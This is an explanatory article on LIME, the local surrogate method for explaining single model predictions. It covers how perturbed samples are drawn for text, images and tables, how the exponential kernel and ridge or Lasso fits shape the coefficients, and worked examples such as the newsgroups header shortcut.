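# LIME: explaining one prediction with a weighted linear model, and choosing representative inputs with submodular pick

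## What a local surrogate explanation is

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining one prediction of a machine learning model. It alters the input many times, records the model's prediction for each altered version, and fits a small, readable model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, together with submodular pick (SP-LIME), which chooses a few explained inputs to help someone judge the whole model. LIME has since become one of the most common tools in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

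### A classifier with 94% accuracy

The 20 newsgroups dataset holds around 18,000 posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to tell its posts on Christianity from its posts on atheism by the words in each post. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts held out from training.

They then used LIME to explain its prediction for one post. LIME returned a short list of weighted words, including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either Christianity or atheism. The first two come from the message header, the block of routing information above the text. scikit-learn's documentation page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* lists the header "NNTP-Posting-Host" among the features that classifiers overfit to on this data. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22% of the training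 posts, and 99% of those posts came from the atheism group.

Held-out accuracy could not expose this shortcut, because the held-out posts have the same quirk, so relying on it raises the score. Ribeiro writes in his blog post *LIME* (2016) that "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test posts and only twice under Christianity. One word cannot account for all of the 94% accuracy, since roughly four posts in five lack it. But Ribeiro and colleagues also found that without the headers the classifier relied instead on the names of prolific posters, which would be just as useless on any other text.

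An explanation of one post is weak evidence about a classifier, so it is important to test the classifier on outside data too. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing by hand many of the words that do not generalise. This version was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. The scikit-learn developers saw a similar drop with a different classifier on four of the newsgroups. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.88 to 0.77 when they removed headers, signatures and quoted text from the test posts.

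The explanation showed the word "Posting" but did not mark it as a mistake. A person had to recognize that the word has no bearing on religion. Such problems are apparently harder to notice in raw data. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study whose participants looked through many of a classifier's errors on this same dataset and did not notice the problem.

### Black box, surrogate and interpretable representation

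In this literature, a black box is a model that someone wants to explain only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. They may know that it is a neural network or a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), but the method is "model-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't use that knowledge. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that this approach is practical because a team can replace its model with a better one and keep the same form of explanation, and can compare two very different kinds of model side by side.

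A surrogate is a simple model trained to match the black box's predictions rather than the true labels. If the black box is wrong about an input, a good surrogate will therefore reproduce the error, and its weights will help explain it.

The surrogate also needs inputs that a person can read, and the black box's own inputs are often hard to read. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), and an image classifier on millions of pixel values. LIME therefore also describes the input in an interpretable representation, a vector of human-readable parts, usually with 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The parts are words for text and super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for images. We write x for the input as the black box receives it and x′ for its interpretable representation.

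With such a representation, a reader can treat each weight of a linear surrogate as an estimate of how much the prediction would change if that part were removed. In an example from Ribeiro's blog post, a random forest trained on the newsgroups data gave one document a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the surrogate gave "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and when Ribeiro tried it, the result was close to that.

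Such readings can mislead when words act together. In their paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues explain why an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, classifies the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The surrogate gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two together produce the positive prediction. A linear model over single words has no term for a pair, so it divides the pair's effect between the two words, and a careless reader could conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

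### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution of a small optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the black box. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, and with several classes LIME explains each one separately.
- G is the family of models that may serve as surrogates, for instance all linear models or all decision trees, and g is one member of it. The input of g is the interpretable representation.
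- π_x is a measure of proximity. It assigns every altered input z a number π_x(z), which is high when z is close to x and low when z is far away.
- L(f, g, π_x) is the loss: how badly g imitates f, with errors close to x counting for more than errors far from it.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
- "argmin" means the g for which the total is smallest, and ξ(x) is the name of that g. It is the explanation.

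The two terms conflict because a surrogate that uses more words can follow the black box more closely but is harder to read. Adding the terms together requires deciding how much extra complexity a reduction in error is worth, which the general formula leaves open. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this decision by setting a limit of K words, so that Ω is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K and zero otherwise. As a result, LIME in practice minimises only the loss, and the user decides the complexity beforehand, as Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *LIME*.

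The formula leaves open how to generate altered inputs, measure proximity and fit the surrogate, and most of the practical difficulty lies in those choices. For some black boxes, no g in the family can give an adequate explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot express that the tone of the whole picture was the reason. And if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear surrogate will approximate it well there.

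### Local and global

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, while a local explanation describes how it behaves around one input. Researchers had fitted global surrogates to black boxes well before LIME, but a model simple enough to read is usually too simple to match a complicated black box everywhere. LIME's surrogate has to match the black box only near x, the input being explained, and how closely it does so is its local fidelity.

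*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures how closely the surrogate matches the black box by the root mean square error between their predictions on 50,000 artificial inputs within a set radius. A lower error means a closer match. Suppose there are only three inputs, and the black box predicts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 while the surrogate predicts 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Their squares average about 0.017, and the square root of that is about 0.13.

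Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the model everywhere, but a surrogate that is accurate only on average can still fit poorly in a small region. Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature can matter near one input and hardly at all elsewhere, or the reverse.

An invented loan model shows both. For applicants aged 21 and over, it predicts the probability of repayment as 0.2 plus 0.01 for every thousand of income. For applicants under 21, it ignores income and predicts 0.3, or 0.8 if they have a guarantor. If 30 applicants in 1,000 are under 21, any global ranking of features would put income far ahead of the guarantor. That ranking is right for the other 970 applicants but wrong for a 20-year-old, whose income has no effect on the prediction and for whom having a guarantor adds 0.5.

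LIME may not find this. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports a test of LIME on the "half-moons" data, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. LIME's local fidelity was poor where the black box's boundary near a point ran differently from the boundary that best divides the whole dataset, because features with global influence had too much effect on the surrogate. In the loan example, the same error would lead LIME to explain the 20-year-old's prediction by her income.

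### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation might help someone decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it, or whether to trust a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. LIME is for the first decision. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this with her medical knowledge. For the second decision, they propose SP-LIME, which picks a few explained inputs that should together represent the model.

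A single explanation can be a good reason to suspect a model but is only a weak reason to approve it. In the newsgroups case, one explanation full of header words was enough to cast doubt on the whole classifier. A sensible explanation is weaker evidence because the model may base its next prediction on other grounds. In the loan example, someone who read the explanations for ten applicants in their forties would learn nothing about how the model treats young applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues concede in their model-agnostic paper that local explanations can even seem to contradict each other, since a flexible model may use one feature differently depending on the others.

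### Three ways to compare inputs

Anyone who chooses several inputs to read will want them to differ, and inputs can differ in three respects. In feature space, one compares them by their values. In output space, one compares the black box's predictions for them. In explanation space, one compares the weights that their surrogates assign. Here are three applicants to the loan model, with the weights that a surrogate would have if its neighbourhood stayed on one side of the age limit:

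| Applicant | Age | Income (thousands) | Guarantor | Prediction | Weight of income (per thousand) | Weight of guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 45 | 60 | no | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Omar | 20 | 12 | yes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jan | 22 | 12 | yes | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0 |

Omar and Jan differ only in age, by two years, yet their predictions and explanations are far apart. Ruth and Omar get the same prediction for unrelated reasons. Ruth and Jan have identical explanations, although their circumstances and predictions are very different. Someone who picked two applicants because their explanations differ could choose Ruth and Omar, and would then see only predictions of 0.80.

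The same mismatches occur outside invented examples. In *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018) divided a black box's inputs into regions meant to be homogeneous. They found that grouping inputs by prediction was not enough, because one narrow band of predictions can come from two separate parts of feature space, so they split each band again by the input values.

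In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) compared clustering inputs by their raw values with clustering them by the explanations of a model's predictions. They took datasets with several known classes, merged the classes into two groups, and trained a random forest to tell the groups apart without giving it the original classes. They then clustered the inputs both ways and scored how well the clusters recovered the original classes, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On photographs of clothing, raw values scored 0.00 and explanations 0.61. On gene activity in tumours, the scores were 0.10 and 0.68. The forest had evidently assigned inputs to the same group for different reasons, which the raw values obscured. The gain was much smaller on brain scans labelled by the person's age, from 0.04 to 0.15. The explanations came from SHAP, which divides a prediction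 among the features by a rule from game theory, so the figures do not carry over directly to LIME's weights.

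## Drawing perturbed samples around one input

LIME generates altered inputs, called perturbed samples, and represents each one in two forms. The black box receives an ordinary input z, and the surrogate receives a vector z′ in the interpretable representation. For text and images, LIME draws z′ first and builds z from it. For tables, it draws new values and compares them with the original ones to get z′.

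### Deleting words from a text

For example, the review "This film was slow but its two lead actors shone" has ten words, so its vector x′ is ten 1s. In a sample, 1 means that the word stays and 0 means that LIME deletes it. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) stands for "This film was its two lead actors shone". The classifier processes that string like any other text, so the procedure is the same whether the classifier uses word counts or embeddings.

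According to the documentation of the LIME Python library, a word that occurs more than once has a single entry in the vector by default, and setting that entry to 0 deletes every occurrence. A user can instead give each position its own entry, and the library then replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order and for explanations of single characters.

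To choose each vector, Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of words to delete uniformly at random, then draw which words to delete, again uniformly. For the ten-word review, each number of deletions from one to ten has a 10% chance, so only 20% of the samples are within two deletions of the original, and 10% are empty strings.

The library draws 5,000 samples for a text by default. About 500 of these would lack exactly one word of the review, or roughly 50 for each word. Another 500 would lack two words, or about 11 for each of the 45 possible pairs. Coverage is much thinner for longer texts. With 100 words, only 2% of the samples are within two deletions of the original, and the 50 or so that lack a single word are too few to cover every word even once. Most of the evidence about any one word therefore comes from texts that have lost many other words too. LIME gives these more distant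 samples less weight, but it still has to run the black-box model on each one.

### Greying out parts of an image

For an image, a segmentation algorithm divides the picture into super-pixels. A 1 means a super-pixel keeps its pixels, and a 0 means LIME covers it. Ribeiro and colleagues cover it with grey. The library uses the super-pixel's average colour unless the user specifies another.

The fill colour can affect the explanation. A patch of clear sky is already close to a single colour, so filling it with its average leaves the image almost unchanged. The prediction will barely change, so the surrogate will give the sky a weight near zero even if the black box relies on it. Filling the patch with a fixed grey would reveal that reliance, but the black box may also respond to the grey shape itself.

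For images, the library flips a fair coin for each super-pixel instead of using the two-step rule, so small changes are rarer. With ten super-pixels, 55 of the 1,024 equally likely vectors, or 5.4%, have one or two zeros. With 50 super-pixels, about 97% of the samples cover between 18 and 32 of them, and the chance of covering only one or two is about one in a trillion. An explanation of an image therefore describes how the black box responds to pictures that are about half covered.

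Image explanations also use fewer samples by default, 1,000 instead of 5,000. Image models are often slow, and calling the model can take up most of the time needed for an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but around 10 minutes to explain one from Inception, Google's image classifier.

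### Drawing values for a table

For tables, LIME replaces feature values with values drawn using statistics of the training data, because a feature such as an applicant's age can't be deleted. For a categorical feature, such as an applicant's profession, LIME draws each category in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. The feature's entry in the vector is 1 if the drawn category matches the one in the explained input and 0 otherwise.

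By default, the library divides a numeric feature into four ranges at the quartiles of its training values. For each sample, it draws a range, then a number within that range. The black box receives the number, and the surrogate receives 1 if the number is in the same range as the explained input's value and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the income quartiles in the earlier loan example are 20, 35 and 55 thousand. Omar earns 12 thousand, so he is in the lowest range. A sample with an income of 18 thousand gets a 1 because it is in the same range as Omar, and a sample with 40 thousand gets a 0. The reader sees a weight for "income of 20 thousand or less", which is easy to understand but doesn't reflect income differences within that range.

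Ranges cause a more serious problem with Omar's age. Of every 1,000 applicants, the youngest quarter includes the 30 who are under 21 and about 220 who are older. If the draws within the range resemble the training data, only about 12% of the samples with a 1 for age will be under 21. The model does not use income for those samples but does for the other 88%, so LIME is likely to report that income mattered for Omar when it did not. The library can also use ten ranges, which would raise the share under 21 to about 30%.

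A user can turn the ranges off. The surrogate then receives the number itself, measured in standard deviations from the training mean, and its weight describes the effect of moving by one standard deviation. The library draws the values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so few samples fall near an unusual input. If the input is two standard deviations below the mean, only about 6% of the draws fall within half a standard deviation of it. An option centres the draws on the explained input instead, which raises this to 38%. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, prefer that option and avoid ranges, which they think lose information without generally making the explanation easier to interpret.

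The table compares how often each sampling method leaves a ten-part input nearly intact. The tabular case has ten numeric features, so each has a one-in-four chance of staying in its range.

| Data | How the vector arises | Samples with one or two zeros | Expected number at the default sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Uniform number of deletions, then uniform choice of words | 20% | 1,000 of 5,000 |
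| Image | A fair coin for each super-pixel | 5.4% | 54 of 1,000 |
| Table with quartile ranges | A random range for each feature | 0.04% | 2 of 5,000 |

### What a list of parts cannot express

LIME can only attribute a prediction to parts that are in the representation. The model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the sepia tone, but the representation only records which patches are covered. The library's default fill replaces a covered patch with its average colour, which is still sepia. All 1,000 samples therefore remain sepia, the model keeps predicting "retro", and every weight is close to zero. With grey fill, each covered patch loses its sepia tone, and the surrogate would probably spread small weights over the whole picture. A reader might then look for something "retro" in the objects that happened to get the largest weights.

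Another representation could express the reason, for example one with an entry that is 1 for the original colours and 0 for a version without the sepia tone. But someone would have to suspect that the tone matters before adding that entry, and LIME gives little help with that.

Text has similar gaps. Suppose a classifier labels long messages as spam and ignores their content. Every deletion shortens the message, so every word would receive some positive weight, and the explanation would look like a list of suspicious words.

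### The objection that the samples are unrealistic

LIME changes each part of an input independently, so it often produces inputs that would never occur. Removing words from a sentence can leave "This film was its two lead actors shone". In a table, a sample may combine an age of 22 with 30 years of work experience, because LIME draws the two values separately. Drawing from a normal distribution can also produce impossible values. If incomes average 35 thousand with a standard deviation of 25 thousand, about 8% of the draws will be negative.

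An explanation fitted to unrealistic samples may not describe how the model treats real inputs, because a model can behave differently on the two. Knab and colleagues list unrepresentative samples among the causes of explanations that are not specific enough to the input. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library with a version of LIME, calls generating artificial data "the main issue" and warns that users may have to write their own code for each dataset.

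Some unrealistic samples are useful, though, because they separate features that normally occur together. A real newsgroups post usually contains all three of the header words "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host", or none of them. If every sample were realistic, the surrogate would have no basis for dividing the effect among the three words. To find out which of them the classifier relies on, LIME needs samples that contain, for example, "Posting" without "Host". Someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on ordinary inputs can do without such samples.

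### Samplers that follow the data

ELI5 can draw samples for tables by kernel density estimation, which amounts to picking a training row at random and adding a little noise to it. The samples then rarely combine values that never occur together in the training data. But they are no closer to the explained input, since a sampler that follows the whole dataset would still make only about 3% of the loan applicants younger than 21. Other methods try to find relevant data near the input. Stadler and colleagues mention one by Zafar and Khan (2021), which clusters the original training rows and uses a nearest-neighbour search. Real rows are realistic, but there may be very few near an unusual applicant.

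For text, the simplest remedy is to delete fewer words. ELI5 lets the user limit how many words a sample may lose. With a limit of two, every sample of the ten-word review would lose at most two words, compared with 20% of samples under the original rule. The samples would still contain broken sentences, but they would be much closer to the original review.

A sampler can also replace words instead of deleting them. Seldon, a machine learning company, offers one that fills the gaps with words predicted by a language model. Seldon built it for Anchors, a method that explains predictions with if-then rules, but the same idea could work with LIME. A 0 would then mean that a word had been replaced, so the weight of "slow" would compare it with the words the language model tends to put in its place, perhaps "long" or "great", instead of estimating the effect of removing it. A different language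 model could give a different weight.

### Designed samples that need fewer model calls

Many of LIME's samples are so far from the explained input that their weights are barely above zero, yet each one requires a call to the black box. To make better use of these calls, Stadler and colleagues propose choosing the samples with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with getting the most information from a fixed number of measurements. Their method is for numeric features that are not divided into ranges.

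The method searches for the inputs that should give the most precise estimate of the surrogate's coefficients, given the distance weights. These are usually a few points around the explained input. There are two in the one-feature example and four in the two-feature example. Calling the black box again on the same point would return the same answer, so the method uses the remaining calls on slightly shifted copies of these points. It also includes the explained input.

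To test this, Stadler and colleagues used a degree-five polynomial in one feature as the black box. They explained its predictions at 11 evenly spaced points, 100 times each, with only 10 samples per explanation. The designed samples gave a lower average error than LIME's random ones at 10 of the 11 points. The reduction was below 4% at six of those points and reached 21% at the best one. At the remaining point, on the edge of the range, the error was 35% higher.

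Designed samples have a clearer advantage in the correlation between the surrogate and the black box. Their average correlation was higher than that of random samples at six of the 11 points and the same at the other five. At one of those six, it was 0.96 with designed samples and 0.39 with random ones. With one feature, the surrogate is a straight line, so changing its slope can affect only the sign of the correlation, not its size. The lower average therefore implies that about 30 of the 100 random runs got the direction of the feature's effect wrong.

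But ten is an extremely small number of samples. Where random sampling did worst, the kernel width, which sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance, was only 0.01 standard deviations. Ten random draws will seldom include one that close to the input, but about 80 of 5,000 draws would be within two kernel widths. The experiment is good evidence for designed samples when very few model calls are available, but it provides little evidence about LIME at its default setting. Stadler and colleagues expect larger gains in real applications, but they tested only this curve.

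Stadler and colleagues set the kernel width for each point with a procedure that runs LIME many times, which they acknowledge would be inappropriate for a black box that takes a lot of computation to run. Anyone who had to find the width this way would lose much of the saving. The design also doesn't make samples more realistic, because it places them by their distance from the explained input without checking whether their combinations of feature values occur in the data. Stadler and colleagues suggest applying the design to a model of the training data's distribution, but leave this to future work.

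## Weighting the samples and fitting the linear model

After LIME draws its samples and records the black box's output for each, it gives each sample a weight that depends on its distance from the explained input. It then fits a linear model to the weighted samples. The numbers in a linear model are called coefficients, which distinguishes them from the sample weights.

### The exponential kernel

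A kernel is a function that turns a distance into a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use the exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the explained input x and the sample z, and σ is the kernel width. The explained input is at distance 0 from itself, so its weight is 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at one kernel width, 0.018 at two, and 0.0001 at three. Distant samples can still matter if there are enough of them. A thousand samples at two widths have a combined weight of about 18, compared with 1 for the explained input.

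The kernel width σ can only be interpreted together with the distance function, since doubling σ has the same effect as halving every distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest Euclidean (straight-line) distance for images and cosine distance for text. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a sample keeps a fraction s of the original's parts, the cosine distance between their vectors of 1s and 0s is 1 − √s. A ten-word review is therefore at a distance of 0.05 from the original after losing one word, and 0.29 after losing five.

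The weights enter the loss L, where f is the black box and g the surrogate:

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss sums the weighted squared errors over all samples. An error of 0.2 at the explained input adds 0.04 to the loss, while the same error at a sample one kernel width away adds only about 0.015.

### Solving for the coefficients

With a linear surrogate and a squared loss, a formula gives the best coefficients directly. Suppose there are n samples and d parts. The formula uses four arrays of numbers:

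- Z has one row per sample. Each row begins with a 1 for the intercept (the surrogate's prediction when every part is absent), followed by the d entries of the sample's vector z′.
- y is a column with the black box's n outputs.
- Π is an n × n matrix with the sample weights on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
- β is a column with the d + 1 unknowns: the intercept and one coefficient per part.

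The product Zβ contains the surrogate's predictions, so y − Zβ contains its errors, and the loss is (y − Zβ)ᵀΠ(y − Zβ). The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. At the minimum the loss has zero slope in every direction. Its slope is −2ZᵀΠ(y − Zβ), and setting this to zero gives:

ZᵀΠZ β = ZᵀΠy, and therefore β = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ZᵀΠy

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, starts from the same equation.

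In ZᵀΠy, the entry for a word is the weighted sum of the outputs over all samples that keep that word. This sum also includes the effects of the other words in those samples. The top-left entry of ZᵀΠZ is the total weight of all samples, and each other diagonal entry is the total weight of the samples that keep a particular word. Outside the first row and column, each off-diagonal entry is the total weight of the samples that keep both words in a particular pair. Multiplying ZᵀΠy by the inverse of ZᵀΠZ corrects for words appearing together in the same samples.

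The inverse does not exist if the samples cannot separate two parts, for example if every sample either keeps both "NNTP" and "Host" or deletes both. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that the inverse always exists if every possible combination of parts has a positive weight.

The black box appears in the formula only through its outputs, y. Each coefficient is therefore a sum of these outputs, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the samples and their weights. To explain several classes, LIME can call the black box once per sample and then repeat the fit with a different y for each class. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the coefficients for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed.

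### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that the review "Not bad" is positive. There are four possible samples. In this example, D² is the number of deleted words and σ is 1.

| Text | Vector z′ | Output | D² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| "Not" | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 |
| "bad" | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.368 |
| (empty) | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.135 |

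The total weight is 1.8711. The samples that keep "not" have a total weight of 1.3679, as do those that keep "bad", and the one sample that keeps both has a weight of 1. The weighted sum of the outputs is 1.0975 over all samples, 1.0104 over those with "not" and 0.9736 over those with "bad". With β₀ for the intercept, β₁ for "not" and β₂ for "bad", the equation ZᵀΠZ β = ZᵀΠy becomes:

- 1.8711 β₀ + 1.3679 β₁ + 1.3679 β₂ = 1.0975
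- 1.3679 β₀ + 1.3679 β₁ + 1.0000 β₂ = 1.0104
- 1.3679 β₀ + 1.0000 β₁ + 1.3679 β₂ = 0.9736

Subtracting the third line from the second leaves 0.3679 (β₁ − β₂) = 0.0368, so β₁ is 0.1 larger than β₂. Substituting this into the first two lines gives β₀ = −0.167, β₁ = 0.566 and β₂ = 0.466.

The surrogate predicts 0.864 for the full review (−0.167 + 0.566 + 0.466, with each term rounded), while the classifier outputs 0.9. It predicts 0.398 for "Not", 0.298 for "bad" and −0.167 for the empty text. The negative value is not a valid probability, but a linear model can produce it because its output is not limited to between 0 and 1. The error is 0.036 at the explained input and 0.267 at the empty text, which has the lowest weight.

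Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear surrogate without an intercept, which forces it to predict 0 for an empty text. The coefficients would then be 0.469 and 0.369. The LIME library includes an intercept.

The example also uses each text once. In a real run the same text can come up many times, and its weight counts each time, so the sampling rule can matter as much as the kernel. Under the rule for text, half of the draws for a two-word review would be empty, and a quarter each would be "Not" and "bad". The full review would appear only once, as the first row of the data. With 5,000 samples and the same kernel, the coefficients would be about 0.20 and 0.10, which are the effects of adding each word to an empty text. The surrogate would predict 0.40 for the full review. A two-word review is an extreme case, because deleting one word removes half the text.

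### How the kernel width changes the coefficients

Here is the same fit, again with each text once, for several kernel widths:

| Kernel width σ | "not" | "bad" | Intercept | Prediction for "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 | −0.400 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.591 | −0.382 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.466 | −0.167 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.381 | −0.058 | 0.804 |
| Very large (equal weights) | 0.450 | 0.350 | −0.025 | 0.775 |

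With a very narrow kernel, the coefficient of "not" is the drop in the output when someone deletes "not" from the full review, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The empty text has so little weight compared with the one-word texts that its effect on the fit is negligible, and the surrogate matches the other three outputs exactly. With equal weights, the coefficient is 0.45, the average of the drop from deleting "not" when "bad" is present (0.7) and when "bad" is already gone (0.2).

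Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove a result in *GLIME* that helps explain the widths in between. When LIME draws each part by a fair coin and D² counts the missing parts, weighting the samples is equivalent to drawing them with a biased coin and using no weights. The biased coin keeps each part with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). For σ = 1, p is 0.731, so "bad" is present in 73.1% of the biased samples and the coefficient of "not" is 0.731 × 0.7 + 0.269 × 0.2 = 0.566. A wider kernel brings p closer to 0.5, and a narrower one brings it closer to 1.

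In the limit of a narrow kernel, LIME matches leave-one-out, or occlusion, which compares the full input with versions that lack one part. With equal weights, it gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a part's effect over every combination of the other parts. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* notes that the Shapley value from game theory also corresponds to a particular kernel. KernelSHAP uses that kernel to estimate Shapley values, fitting a linear model much as LIME does. The kernel gives the highest weights to samples that keep nearly all the parts or nearly none, so an almost empty text can count as much as an almost complete one.

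These coefficients measure different effects, so none is more accurate than the others. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the reviewer had left out one word needs a narrow kernel, while a wide kernel suits someone who wants to know how much a word contributes on average across different combinations of the other words. The explanation lists only words and numbers, so readers cannot tell which effect it reports unless they know the kernel width and the sampling rule. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), a wider kernel also makes the surrogate fit less closely but makes repeated runs agree more.

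The kernel width would not matter if the words did not interact. If deleting "not" always lowered the output by 0.2, the average effect would be 0.2 at any width. Similarly, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for tables with numeric features, LIME recovers the true coefficients of a linear black box as the number of samples grows, even though the samples are weighted. In the experiments in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), widening the kernel barely changed the explanations of linear models.

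### What a coefficient means when features interact

The classifier's outputs for the four texts fit this formula exactly, where each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = 0.1 + 0.2 · not + 0.1 · bad + 0.5 · not · bad

The last term, the interaction, adds 0.5 only if both words are present. The surrogate has no such term, so the fit adds 0.5 × p to each word's coefficient and lowers the intercept to compensate. At σ = 1, this contributes 0.366 to each coefficient, out of 0.566 for "not" and 0.466 for "bad". Most of the coefficient for "bad" therefore comes from an effect that "bad" has only in combination with "not".

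A reader therefore can't treat the coefficients as the exact effects of deleting words. Deleting "not" lowers the output by 0.7, although its coefficient is 0.566. Deleting both words leaves an empty text and lowers the output by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1, although their coefficients add up to 1.03. Subtracting that sum from 0.9 would give an impossible probability of −0.13. Subtracting the coefficients did work for "Host" and "NNTP" in Ribeiro's newsgroups example, presumably because those two words interacted little.

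A word can also have a strong effect and still get a coefficient of zero. Suppose "not" raises the output by 0.4 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "bad" is absent. If all samples have equal weight, the two effects cancel and the coefficient of "not" is 0. With a kernel width of σ = 1, the coefficient is 0.18, and it approaches 0.4 as σ approaches 0.

With three or more words, the width can even change their order of importance. Take the review "Fun, not bad", and suppose that "fun" always adds 0.3 to the output, while "not" and "bad" add 0.5 only when both are present. The coefficient of "fun" is 0.3 at every width. The coefficients of "not" and "bad" are each 0.25 with equal weights and 0.37 at σ = 1, and they approach 0.5 as the width shrinks to zero. "Fun" is therefore the most important word with equal weights and the least important in the other two cases.

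A surrogate with a term for each pair of words would represent "Not bad" exactly. But ten words form 45 pairs and 100 words form 4,950, so the explanation would soon become too long to read. A person who suspects that two words interact can add a term for that pair alone, or run the classifier on the review with each word removed separately and then with both removed.

### The ridge penalty

The LIME library fits the surrogate by ridge regression. This adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a number λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which discourages large coefficients. The solution changes slightly:

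β = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀΠy

The matrix I is the identity, with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of ZᵀΠZ. If the penalty does not apply to the intercept, as in the library, the top-left entry of I is set to 0. With a positive λ, the inverse exists even if two words always appear together in the samples. The fit then divides their joint effect equally between them.

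The penalty shrinks the coefficients more when λ is larger relative to the total weight of the samples. With λ = 1 and the four texts of the example used once each, the coefficient of "not" falls from 0.566 to 0.152. With 5,000 samples spread evenly over the four texts, it falls only to 0.564. The proof in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* relies on the penalty's effect disappearing as samples accumulate, because the data terms grow while the penalty stays fixed. With few samples, the coefficients measured in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* were smaller in magnitude than the theory predicted, and the penalty is one of the suggested reasons.

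With a narrow kernel, the penalty can shrink the coefficients sharply even when there are many samples. At σ = 0.25, a one-word text in the example has a weight of about one ten-millionth. With 5,000 samples and λ = 1, the coefficient of "not" would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.7. The narrow-limit figures therefore apply only to a fit without a penalty. Tan and colleagues identify this combination of small weights and a fixed penalty as the main reason LIME's explanations can differ from run to run.

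### K-Lasso

The explanation is limited to K words, and finding the best K exactly would require comparing the fit of every possible set. A text with 100 different words has about 1.19 billion such sets when K = 6. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation they call K-Lasso, which first selects K features and then calculates their coefficients.

The selection uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A ridge penalty weakens as a coefficient approaches zero, so it rarely makes one exactly zero. The Lasso's penalty stays equally strong near zero, so a word's coefficient remains at zero unless changing it reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. With a high enough penalty, every coefficient is zero. As the penalty falls, words enter the model one after another, though some may drop out again. This sequence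 of models is the Lasso path, and K-Lasso follows it to a point where K words have non-zero coefficients.

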